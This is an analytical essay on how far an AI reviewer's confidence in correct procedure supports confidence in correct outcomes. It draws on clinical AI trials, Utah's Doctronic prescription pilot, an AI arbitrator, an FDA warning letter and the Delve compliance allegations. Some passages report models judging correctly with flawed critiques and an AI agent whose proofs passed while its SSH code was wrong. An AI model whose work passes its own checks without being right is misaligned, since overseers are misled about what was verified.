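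### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has measured both process and outcome for an AI reviewer called AI Consult. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problems, a yellow one for advice the clinician can ignore, and a red one for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician makes every decision, so AI Consult is not a final reviewer.

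Penda had already raised compliance once without solving its wider problems with care. In 2019 and 2020 it added reminders based on national guidelines to its record system, and within a year adherence rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the reminders covered only some common conditions, and clinicians still had serious problems with taking histories, making diagnoses and managing patients.

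*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda assigned the clinicians at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of their patients were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. That difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

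Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevents one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 7 in 100. If that is 13% of all treatment errors, clinicians without the tool made one in more than half their visits. Yet fewer than 5% of the patients who answered the follow-up call reported that they were still unwell. Many illnesses seen in a clinic clear up on their own, so a faulty step often does no harm that a patient would notice within eight days.

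In a later randomised trial designed around patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The steps of care clearly improved. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

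Because so few treatments failed, the trial could not rule out a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They also mention simulations suggesting that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits, such as those of correctly diagnosing high blood pressure.

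Clinicians also followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%, even though experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The process measure may also overstate the improvement in care, because the experts in both studies judged diagnoses and treatment plans from the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records.

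### Validated procedures in drug manufacturing

A drug manufacturer has to establish the link from process to product before it sells anything. Testing the finished product isn't enough, because many tests destroy the sample. Suppose one vial in 1,000 is contaminated and the manufacturer tests 20 vials from a large batch. The chance of finding even one bad vial is

1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2%

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires process validation. Its 2011 guidance, *Process Validation: General Principles and Practices*, defines this as collecting and evaluating data, from the design of the process through commercial production, to establish scientifically that the process can consistently deliver a good product. The manufacturer first works out which conditions matter, such as temperature or mixing time, and what limits they must stay within. It then shows that its actual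 plant, equipment and staff can make commercial batches to standard. After that, it keeps collecting data for as long as it makes the drug, to detect any drift in the process.

Once a manufacturer has this evidence, a reviewer can conclude that a batch is very probably good if its record shows that every temperature and mixing time was within its limits. The reviewer can also explain the basis for that conclusion. The confidence applies only to the conditions that the manufacturer studied, so a new supplier or machine may call for new evidence.

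An organisation that can only count past results needs about 299 right results in a row to show with 95% confidence that a procedure gives the right result at least 99% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Drug manufacturers can manage with far fewer batches because they take many measurements within each one and understand the chemistry.

The bank rarely learns which customers were launderers. Unlike a chemical reaction, launderers also adapt once they know what the bank checks, so even a bank that had measured its 90% carefully would have to keep measuring it. Medicine falls between banking and drug manufacturing. Patients don't try to defeat a protocol, but they vary much more than batches of a drug, and the other care they receive changes.

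### Right answers from bad reasoning

For language models, researchers have studied the link in the opposite direction and measured how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics with preference judging. The mathematics problems came from a standard test. For preference judging, models read two replies to the same request, wrote a critique and chose the one they judged better.

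Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics but common in preference judging. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right reply, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model built for this kind of judging. In one example, a model correctly chose the first of two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, but on the grounds that both were accurate and the first was better organised. The human critic had chosen the first because the second contained historical errors.

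Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem may have thousands of plausible answers, so a model that reasons badly will almost never hit the right one. A choice between two replies is right half the time by pure guessing. In a simplified model, suppose a share s of the answers rests on sound reasoning and is always right, and the rest are guesses among k options. The share of right answers that are lucky is then

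((1 − s) / k) / (s + (1 − s) / k)

With s at 60% and two options, a quarter of the right answers are lucky. With 1,000 options, fewer than one in 1,000 are.

The figures for preference judging are probably too high because Wang and colleagues counted a critique as sound only if its main points resembled those of a human critic. A critique that gave a different but valid reason could therefore be counted as unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparison, and in a check on 49 critiques, its best scores under this method agreed with human labels about 92% of the time.

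A reviewer that can only approve or reject a file is also choosing between two options. If 90% of files are fine, a reviewer that approves everything will be right 90% of the time without reading any of them. A good record of verdicts is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked the steps properly. The same study does give some evidence that sound procedure predicts a right result. When models chose the wrong reply, their critiques were almost always flawed too, so a sound critique rarely led to a wrong choice.

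### When a computer has checked every step

Mathematicians can now remove almost all doubt about the steps of a proof by writing it in a formal language and checking it with Lean, a program that rejects a proof if any step fails to follow. But the formal statement may still differ from what they meant to prove.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number of at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

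Nobody could prove that version in Lean, so trying to prove it would expose the mistake. A statement that is true but says less than its author intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it. A successful proof is still some evidence for the statement, because it rules out mistakes that would make the statement false. In October 2026, the company Axiom completed a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena reports no known careful check of the most intricate definitions, and describes the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that they are right. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

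The same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Xena examined how well the code matched the papers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

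Language models used to make many mistakes in translating ordinary mathematics into Lean, but the best ones have improved quickly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks, without proofs. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2, but only 57.7% both passed Lean and were judged correct in meaning by two AI judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of this gap was due to real errors. Feedback from Lean helped the agent produce more valid code, but nearly half of the additional valid translations failed the test of meaning. A judge accepted 83% of the translations by the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 it had rejected.

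Software can also pass its proofs and still be wrong. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software along with machine-checked proofs about it. One program implemented SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers. SSH requires both computers to derive their encryption keys by combining four items in a fixed order, but the agent swapped the middle two. The proofs still passed because they showed only that the program would not crash or misuse memory, and nobody had specified the order of the items. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used version written by other people, the opening exchange succeeded because it did not depend on the order, but the first encrypted message failed.

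The test worked because OpenSSH did not contain the agent's mistake. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both, so the program passes. An AI reviewer that writes its own checklist and then checks a file against it can make the same error.

A machine-checked proof is extremely good evidence, but only for what it covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an AI agent's attack on a file-compression program whose core had been proved correct in Lean by AI agents. In over 105 million trial runs, the attacker found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs, one in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and one in the underlying software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

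## What do AI reviewers now in use report?

Outside mathematics, no program can check every step of a decision, so companies that deploy AI reviewers usually ask people to check the AI's work and count how often they agree with it. How much that agreement is worth depends on what those people could see. A prescription service in Utah has published the most figures and is the closest to letting an AI act as final reviewer. The evidence from arbitration, drug manufacturing and security audits is thinner. In the arbitration cases an AI helps to decide the outcome, at the drug maker an AI wrote the procedures, and in the audit case the AI's role is in dispute.

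### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from a list of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. Utah allows this under a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state waives certain rules so a company can test a product.

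The contract, published as Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists the steps in a renewal. Doctronic verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. Finally, it either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

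In May, Utah released results from the first five months, when a physician reviewed every recommendation before the prescription went to the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages and notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| | Requests |
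|---|---:|
| AI recommended renewal (72%) | 720 |
| – First physician agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| – First physician wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| – Neither physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| AI escalated the case (28%) | 280 |
| – Physician agreed (69% of these) | 193 |
| – Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic says its results show 97% agreement with human doctors. This means that at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. A case went to the second physician only if the first had wanted more information, so the second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also quotes the 97% and calls the review "very reasonable".

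A rough calculation suggests what a second look at every case would have found. In 6% of the recommended renewals, the first physician held back and the second approved. If the two physicians are interchangeable and decide independently of each other's verdicts, the opposite disagreement should be equally common, with the first approving and the second holding back. The share that both physicians would approve is then

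91% − 6% = 85%

Both physicians would withhold approval in another 3%, so they would agree with each other in 88% of cases, slightly less often than the first physician agreed with the AI. That is consistent with a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The AI may well be as good as a physician at judging these files. But the same reviews could be reported as 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on how many physicians have to approve.

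An AI and a clinician can also agree on a treatment for different reasons. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by two of the company's founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, but its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. In at least 18% of cases, then, they agreed on the treatment but not on the illness. Some of those treatments may suit either illness, so the mismatch doesn't mean the patient got the wrong care. Disagreement also doesn't always count against the AI, since experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged Doctronic's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

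### What neither the AI nor the physician could see

The physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose 1,000 patients ask to renew a blood pressure drug, and 50 of them have had a kidney test result that should stop the renewal. Those 50 patients don't mention the result, and it isn't in the pharmacy record. The AI recommends all 50 renewals, and the physicians, reading the AI's notes, agree. The agreement rate would count those 50 mistakes as successes.

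The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, describes this gap by comparing the pharmacy record with a full electronic health record from the patient's usual doctor. The full record may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings and notes from a hospital stay during which a doctor stopped the drug. It may also show a new diagnosis or a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention. The memorandum calls the health record "a clinical narrative" and the pharmacy record "a fill record". The office concedes that missing information matters most in the long-term management of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

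The memorandum notes in the pilot's defence that people often renew prescriptions with no better information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies often lack a patient's earlier records, and Utah lets pharmacists give emergency refills without contacting the prescriber. This is a fair reason not to hold an AI to a standard that nobody else meets. But the memorandum itself says that the comparison is not a complete defence, and an emergency doctor, unlike the AI, can examine the patient. The rate of bad renewals is also still unknown for both the AI and the alternatives.

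The other main defence is the list of eligible drugs. According to the memorandum, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full health record would add little for the remaining drugs. Yet it also proposes requiring laboratory results for four drugs still on the list: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, and chlorthalidone, which lowers blood pressure. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The original list evidently included drugs for which the missing information could matter.

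The office considered requiring either a full record or a free video appointment for every patient. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic would encourage patients to accept one or the other and note why others declined. A strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But under the weaker rule, some renewals would rely on the pharmacy record and the patient's memory.

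TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician did not agree with 9% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, to confirm the decision. In about two thirds of those cases, a second physician thought the existing information was enough, and the case counted toward the 97% agreement rate. The second physician may usually have been right, but getting the missing results would have been a better way to find out than asking for another opinion on the same notes.

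Evidence about patients is much scarcer. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. In the cases where its AI and its clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". The office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most outcome measures to later phases.

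Doctronic has also said that there were no adverse events. Yet the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September, according to state data that the broadcaster KUER published and Nonalgorithmic cites. That is about a quarter, so the 72% in the May results probably has a different denominator, perhaps leaving out requests that ended before the AI reached a recommendation. Even 600 renewals without serious harm would be compatible with a true rate of 1 in 200, since

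0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The calculation also assumes that somebody would report every harm. A patient who takes the wrong dose for an extra 90 days may never connect any resulting harm with the renewal. When physicians approved every prescription, a clean record reflected their work as well as the AI's.

The published evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a physician would usually accept Doctronic's recommendations, given the information gathered. It is good evidence of how well the AI applies medical guidelines to the notes. It is much weaker evidence of whether the notes are complete, and it provides no basis for confidence about the patient's outcome.

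### Less review and more pilots

The contract reduces the physicians' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Later accounts differ. Nonalgorithmic applies the 250 and the 1,000 to each group of medicines, while Fierce Healthcare says the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase.

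The benchmarks for the first phase are how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of and review clinical outcomes once a year, but the contract's benchmarks do not include patients' health.

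In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly wrote to the board's chair that a refill request may be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse.

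The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that the AI conducts a comprehensive assessment and that a physician was reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates.

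The physicians' review was a good answer in April, but it will become a weaker one as the review shrinks. Consistent safety in the first phase is supposed to justify the later phases, and the main published evidence of that safety is the agreement rate. A high agreement rate suggests that physicians add little by reading the AI's notes, but it is weak evidence that nobody needs to look for what the notes leave out. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

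Physicians found 31% of the escalations overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could also "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would save patients unnecessary appointments, but it again uses physicians' opinion as the standard. According to TechTarget, the AI escalates some requests because the patient needs new laboratory work. If physicians sometimes approve such requests without the results, an AI tuned to match them will learn to do the same.

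A draft state law of 24 November sets a stricter standard for human review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review is "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or confirming only that a form is complete doesn't count. By this definition, Doctronic's second and third phases include no meaningful review, though the draft would still allow such systems under a sandbox agreement. Review by a clinician with too little information to judge the output doesn't count either, so the first phase's review may not qualify.

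Under the draft, the law would also presume that a clinician who followed a mistaken AI output met the standard of care, unless something the system displayed could reasonably have exposed the mistake. A bare recommendation to renew would therefore protect the clinician better than one that warned of a missing kidney test, even though the warning would be more useful to the patient.

Utah expanded the programme in October with three new pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually run without human review. A mistake in the AI's questions or diagnosis matters more for a first prescription than for a renewal,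 because the AI has no earlier decision by a doctor about the patient to rely on.

Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) names University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the organisations that will test tools and report back. For Doctronic, the state's slides mention third-party validation of the reported data. Independent evaluators would remove the worry that the company's physicians are grading their employer's product. But if they only recount how often the physicians agreed with the AI, they will just make the agreement rate more trustworthy. To learn about outcomes, they would have to follow the patients, or at least check a sample of renewals against full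 health records.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international branch began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. It handles two-party cases decided on documents, without a hearing, if both parties opt in. AAA-ICDR (2025) describes two human checks. The parties first review and confirm the AI's interpretation of their submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews the proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

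The parties' check can catch misreadings. Suppose a builder claims $80,000 for extra work, and the owner replies that the contract required written approval for any change. If the AI's summary leaves out that defence, the owner has good reason to object. But if neither party had noticed the approval clause, both would confirm a summary that omitted it. A party is also unlikely to correct evidence that helps it. A builder who has submitted an inflated invoice will confirm that the AI read it correctly.

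The arbitrator's check can catch mistakes in the AI's reasoning, such as misapplying the approval clause or giving too much weight to an invoice with no delivery records behind it. How much the arbitrator catches probably depends on whether they read the documents themselves or start from the AI's version of the case. AAA-ICDR's announcement says that arbitrators oversee and confirm each outcome, but it does not specify how much of the file they must read. Neither check is likely to expose a well-forged document, because there is no hearing where anyone could question the person who wrote it.

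AAA-ICDR trained the system on past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, which should teach it to decide much as experienced arbitrators do. But courts rarely review whether an award was right, so past awards may contain uncorrected mistakes. An AI that matched every past award would repeat any such mistakes.

The announcement says that the narrow range of cases let AAA-ICDR test and validate the system's accuracy. It doesn't give an error rate or say how often parties correct the summaries or arbitrators revise the outcomes. If arbitrators changed one draft in five, their review would clearly be affecting the outcomes, but a rate of one in 500 could mean either that the drafts were excellent or that arbitrators were signing them too readily. AAA-ICDR could distinguish the two by giving some of the same files to arbitrators who had not seen the AI's draft.

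The announcement supports a claim about how the procedure is designed. A reader would need the records of a particular case to be confident that the parties and the arbitrator did their parts in it. To be confident that the award is right, the reader would also need some measure of how often the procedure produces right awards, which the announcement does not include.

### A missing step at a drug manufacturer

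Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected it in October 2025 and sent a warning letter the following April (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). According to the letter, the company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records that would comply with FDA rules. Inspectors found that it had not done process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a good product. The owner replied that she had not known this was required because the AI agent had never told her.

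If her account is right, the list of steps was incomplete. An AI reviewer could have compared the company's records with the AI-written procedures, found that staff had completed every listed step, and reported 99% procedural confidence. That number would have been badly wrong about compliance with the law, because it was accurate only for the steps on the list. The omission also left no basis for any confidence about outcomes.

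The letter reports the owner's explanation without checking it. It doesn't include the instructions she gave the AI, so a reader can't tell whether the agent missed the requirement when asked for a complete list or answered a narrower question. The use of AI also doesn't account for everything the inspectors found. They saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released its products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit hadn't made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

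FDA held the company responsible. Anyone who uses AI to draft such documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules, and if Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must clear the AI's output. That person would need to know the rules independently of the AI. The owner could have read every page of the AI's procedures without noticing the missing step, because she did not know it existed. Hiring a qualified consultant, as FDA advised, addresses this better than adding a second signature would.

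One of FDA's legal grounds for declaring the company's drugs adulterated was that the methods and controls used to make them did not meet the rules. A batch could count as adulterated on that ground even if every bottle was harmless. In this industry, an AI reviewer's finding that a batch is lawful is therefore largely a claim about procedure, separate from any claim that the product is safe to use.

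### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor examines how a company protects data, or certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. In *Delve*, published in March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened. The writer also alleged that Delve generated identical reports for its clients and that the auditors signed them without independently verifying them.

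IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary for security professionals, treats these claims as unproven. It warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal risk. Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which is openly hostile to Delve, says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error.

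Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's co-founder Karun Kaushik rejected the accusations on 22 March, and that Delve later wrote, "We have never signed an audit report." According to Delve, independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. If so, the auditors are responsible for what the reports certify, but that would not answer the separate allegation that the evidence they received was invented.

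Similar wording alone proves little, because auditors use standard forms and honest reports on two well-run companies may share most of their sentences. Identical descriptions of tests and findings at hundreds of companies would be much harder to explain, and so would evidence of a board meeting that never took place. An investigator could settle many of the claims by requesting the original records of each test in a few reports.

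According to Wemoral, Y Combinator, the investment firm that had backed Delve, has since cut ties with it, and a class action has followed. *The Delve Scandal*, published by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services itself, also reports the break. The break and the lawsuit show how serious the accusations are, but they don't establish that the accusations are true.

The role of AI in Delve's product is also unclear. Captain Compliance says Delve promised AI-powered certification in days instead of months, while DeepDelver alleges that the product contained little real automation or AI. Whichever account is right, the case is relevant to AI reviewers by analogy. A finished report, like a ticked box, doesn't show a reviewer whether anybody ran the tests it describes.

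### How confidence could fail in each case

Each case fits one of the four ways in which confidence in a file can mislead, though the match is only approximate.

| Case | Who checked what | What the published evidence supports | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Physicians checked recommendations against the AI's notes | Usually reasonable decisions on the information gathered | False or missing inputs |
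| AI arbitrator | Parties check the AI's summaries, and an arbitrator checks the outcome | A procedure with two human checks | A procedure that may not give the right result |
| Purolea | FDA inspectors checked the factory and its records | Neither procedural nor outcome confidence | The wrong list of steps |
| Delve | Independent auditors, according to Delve; nobody in any real sense, according to DeepDelver | In dispute | Steps that nobody carried out, if the allegations are true |

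## Should an AI reviewer state the two separately?

Suppose a woman asks an online service to renew her chlorthalidone, one of the drugs for which Utah's AI policy office proposed requiring laboratory results. The protocol requires the AI reviewer to verify her identity, compare the bottle label with the pharmacy record, and ask about side effects and recent tests. The reviewer does all this correctly. She reports no side effects and says she last had a blood test two years ago. The protocol doesn't require a recent result, so her request passes every item.

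Chlorthalidone can lower a patient's potassium to a dangerous level before she notices anything. The renewal is right if a doctor with a fresh blood test would also have renewed the drug. Suppose 4 in 100 patients like her have a blood result that should stop the renewal. The reviewer could state procedural confidence of 99% and outcome confidence of 96%, or it could just write "approved, 99%".

### What two statements would add

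A doctor who took the bare "99%" for the chance that the drug is still safe would expect one bad renewal in 100, but the actual number would be four. A label such as "99% sure that every protocol item is complete" would remove most of the ambiguity without a second number. But the doctor still needs some idea of the patient's risk, and may be tempted to use the only number in the note. Accountants label their reports with great care and still expect some readers to make this mistake.

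Two figures also help people decide what to do next. In the bank's example, the steps were correct in 98% of files, and the result was right in 89.4%. Now take a file from another bank, where the steps are only 80% likely to be correct, but the result is right in 98% of files with correct steps and 55% of the others:

0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 55% = 89.4%

Redoing the steps properly would raise confidence in the second bank's file to 98%, but in the first bank's to only 90%. The first bank needs a better procedure or information from outside the file. A reviewer that reported 89.4% in both cases would not show this difference.

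A plain reason can be more useful than either number. If the doctor reads "No blood test for two years", she knows to order one, which she wouldn't know from 99% or 96%. But she wouldn't know how urgent the test is, so there is a good case for giving both the reason and the figure.

Separate statements should also make it easier to place responsibility. Suppose the reviewer reported 99% confidence in the procedure and 96% in the outcome, and low potassium then harmed the patient. An investigator would know to look at the people who wrote a protocol without a blood test and at whoever accepted a 4% risk. If the reviewer never opened the pharmacy record, the fault would lie with the reviewer and the company running it. If the reviewer had reported only "99%", the company could say that it had vouched only for the steps, and the patient's lawyer could say that the company had promised a safe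 prescription.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People may assign blame unfairly even when the record is careful, because they tend to judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in how they ended, the successful version scored 0.70 higher.

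Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven showed the bias anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

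This is a reason for a reviewer to write down both claims before anyone knows how the case ends. But the participants were given the probabilities and the result still swayed them, so a written "96%" may do little to protect a careful reviewer from blame. The bias also gives undeserved credit. Most patients without a blood test will be fine, and each of those renewals will make the protocol look a little better than it is.

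Outcomes are sometimes good evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that they can inform an evaluator who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that people can learn the true probabilities from a series of similar decisions. It is therefore hard to tell from one harmed patient whether the reviewer checked the label properly, but a rate of four bad renewals in every 100 is strong evidence about the protocol.

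Another of their cases is close to the missing blood test. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. If it came back positive, the probability of cancer would be

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 17%

The X-ray was pointless because no result could justify immediate treatment. Yet participants gave physicians who ordered it average ratings of 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. Physicians who rightly skipped it averaged −1.0 and −9.3, respectively.

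A missing test matters only if its result could change the decision. The chlorthalidone patient's potassium test could, because a very low result would stop the renewal. But an AI reviewer that flagged every missing test, useful or not, might impress the people who evaluate it without helping patients.

All the decision-makers in these experiments were human, but the bias was in the people judging them, so it probably carries over fairly well to people judging an AI's review. An AI that learned from human ratings of past decisions could also learn the same bias.

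### Reasons to keep to one verdict

A pharmacist must either dispense the pills or not, which is a good reason for an AI reviewer to give a single recommendation. The reviewer can write "renew" and still give separate figures for its confidence in the procedure and in the outcome. The case for two figures is much weaker if busy readers wouldn't take in both.

The objection that the reviewer may have no evidence about outcomes is harder to answer. If nobody has counted how many patients like this one have dangerous potassium levels, nothing supports the 96%. A reviewer that must fill in a second box might take the procedural figure and subtract a few points. The doctor couldn't tell that guess from a measured rate, and might trust it more than she would an empty box.

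The second statement doesn't have to be a number, though. The reviewer can honestly write "outcome not assessed", which lets the doctor know not to use the 99% for her own purpose. When there is a figure, the reviewer can give its source, for example "96%, from last year's blood tests of 3,000 similar patients". A reader can then ask whether those patients were similar enough.

For a lottery or another of Rawls's pure procedures, the reviewer should write "does not apply" instead of "not assessed", because there is no separate claim to make about whether the outcome was right. "Not assessed" would suggest that someone could find out with more effort whether the right people won.

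### Hiding behind correct steps

If an AI reviewer is allowed to vouch for the steps without vouching for the outcome, it could approve a bad decision and escape blame for it. Organisations have the same worry about their staff. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) compares holding people to account for how they work with holding them to account for what they achieve. Critics of process accountability complain that it can turn into ritual, where employees follow accepted practice and then excuse poor results by saying they did all they could.

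Laboratory experiments have still mostly favoured process accountability. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, some participants expected an interview about how they had reached their judgments, while others could earn a bonus for good results. According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability led to better-calibrated probabilities. One proposed explanation is that pressure for results causes stress and makes thinking more rigid, whereas people feel safe if they only need a defensible method. Another is that demanding accuracy doesn't show people how to achieve it.

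The benefit depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability consistently improved judgments in fairly simple tasks, but this advantage did not extend to complex ones, where the clues have to be considered together. A prescription renewal can involve both a simple judgment, such as comparing a label with a pharmacy record, and a complex one, such as weighing a borderline potassium level against the patient's age and other drugs. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) found no benefit.

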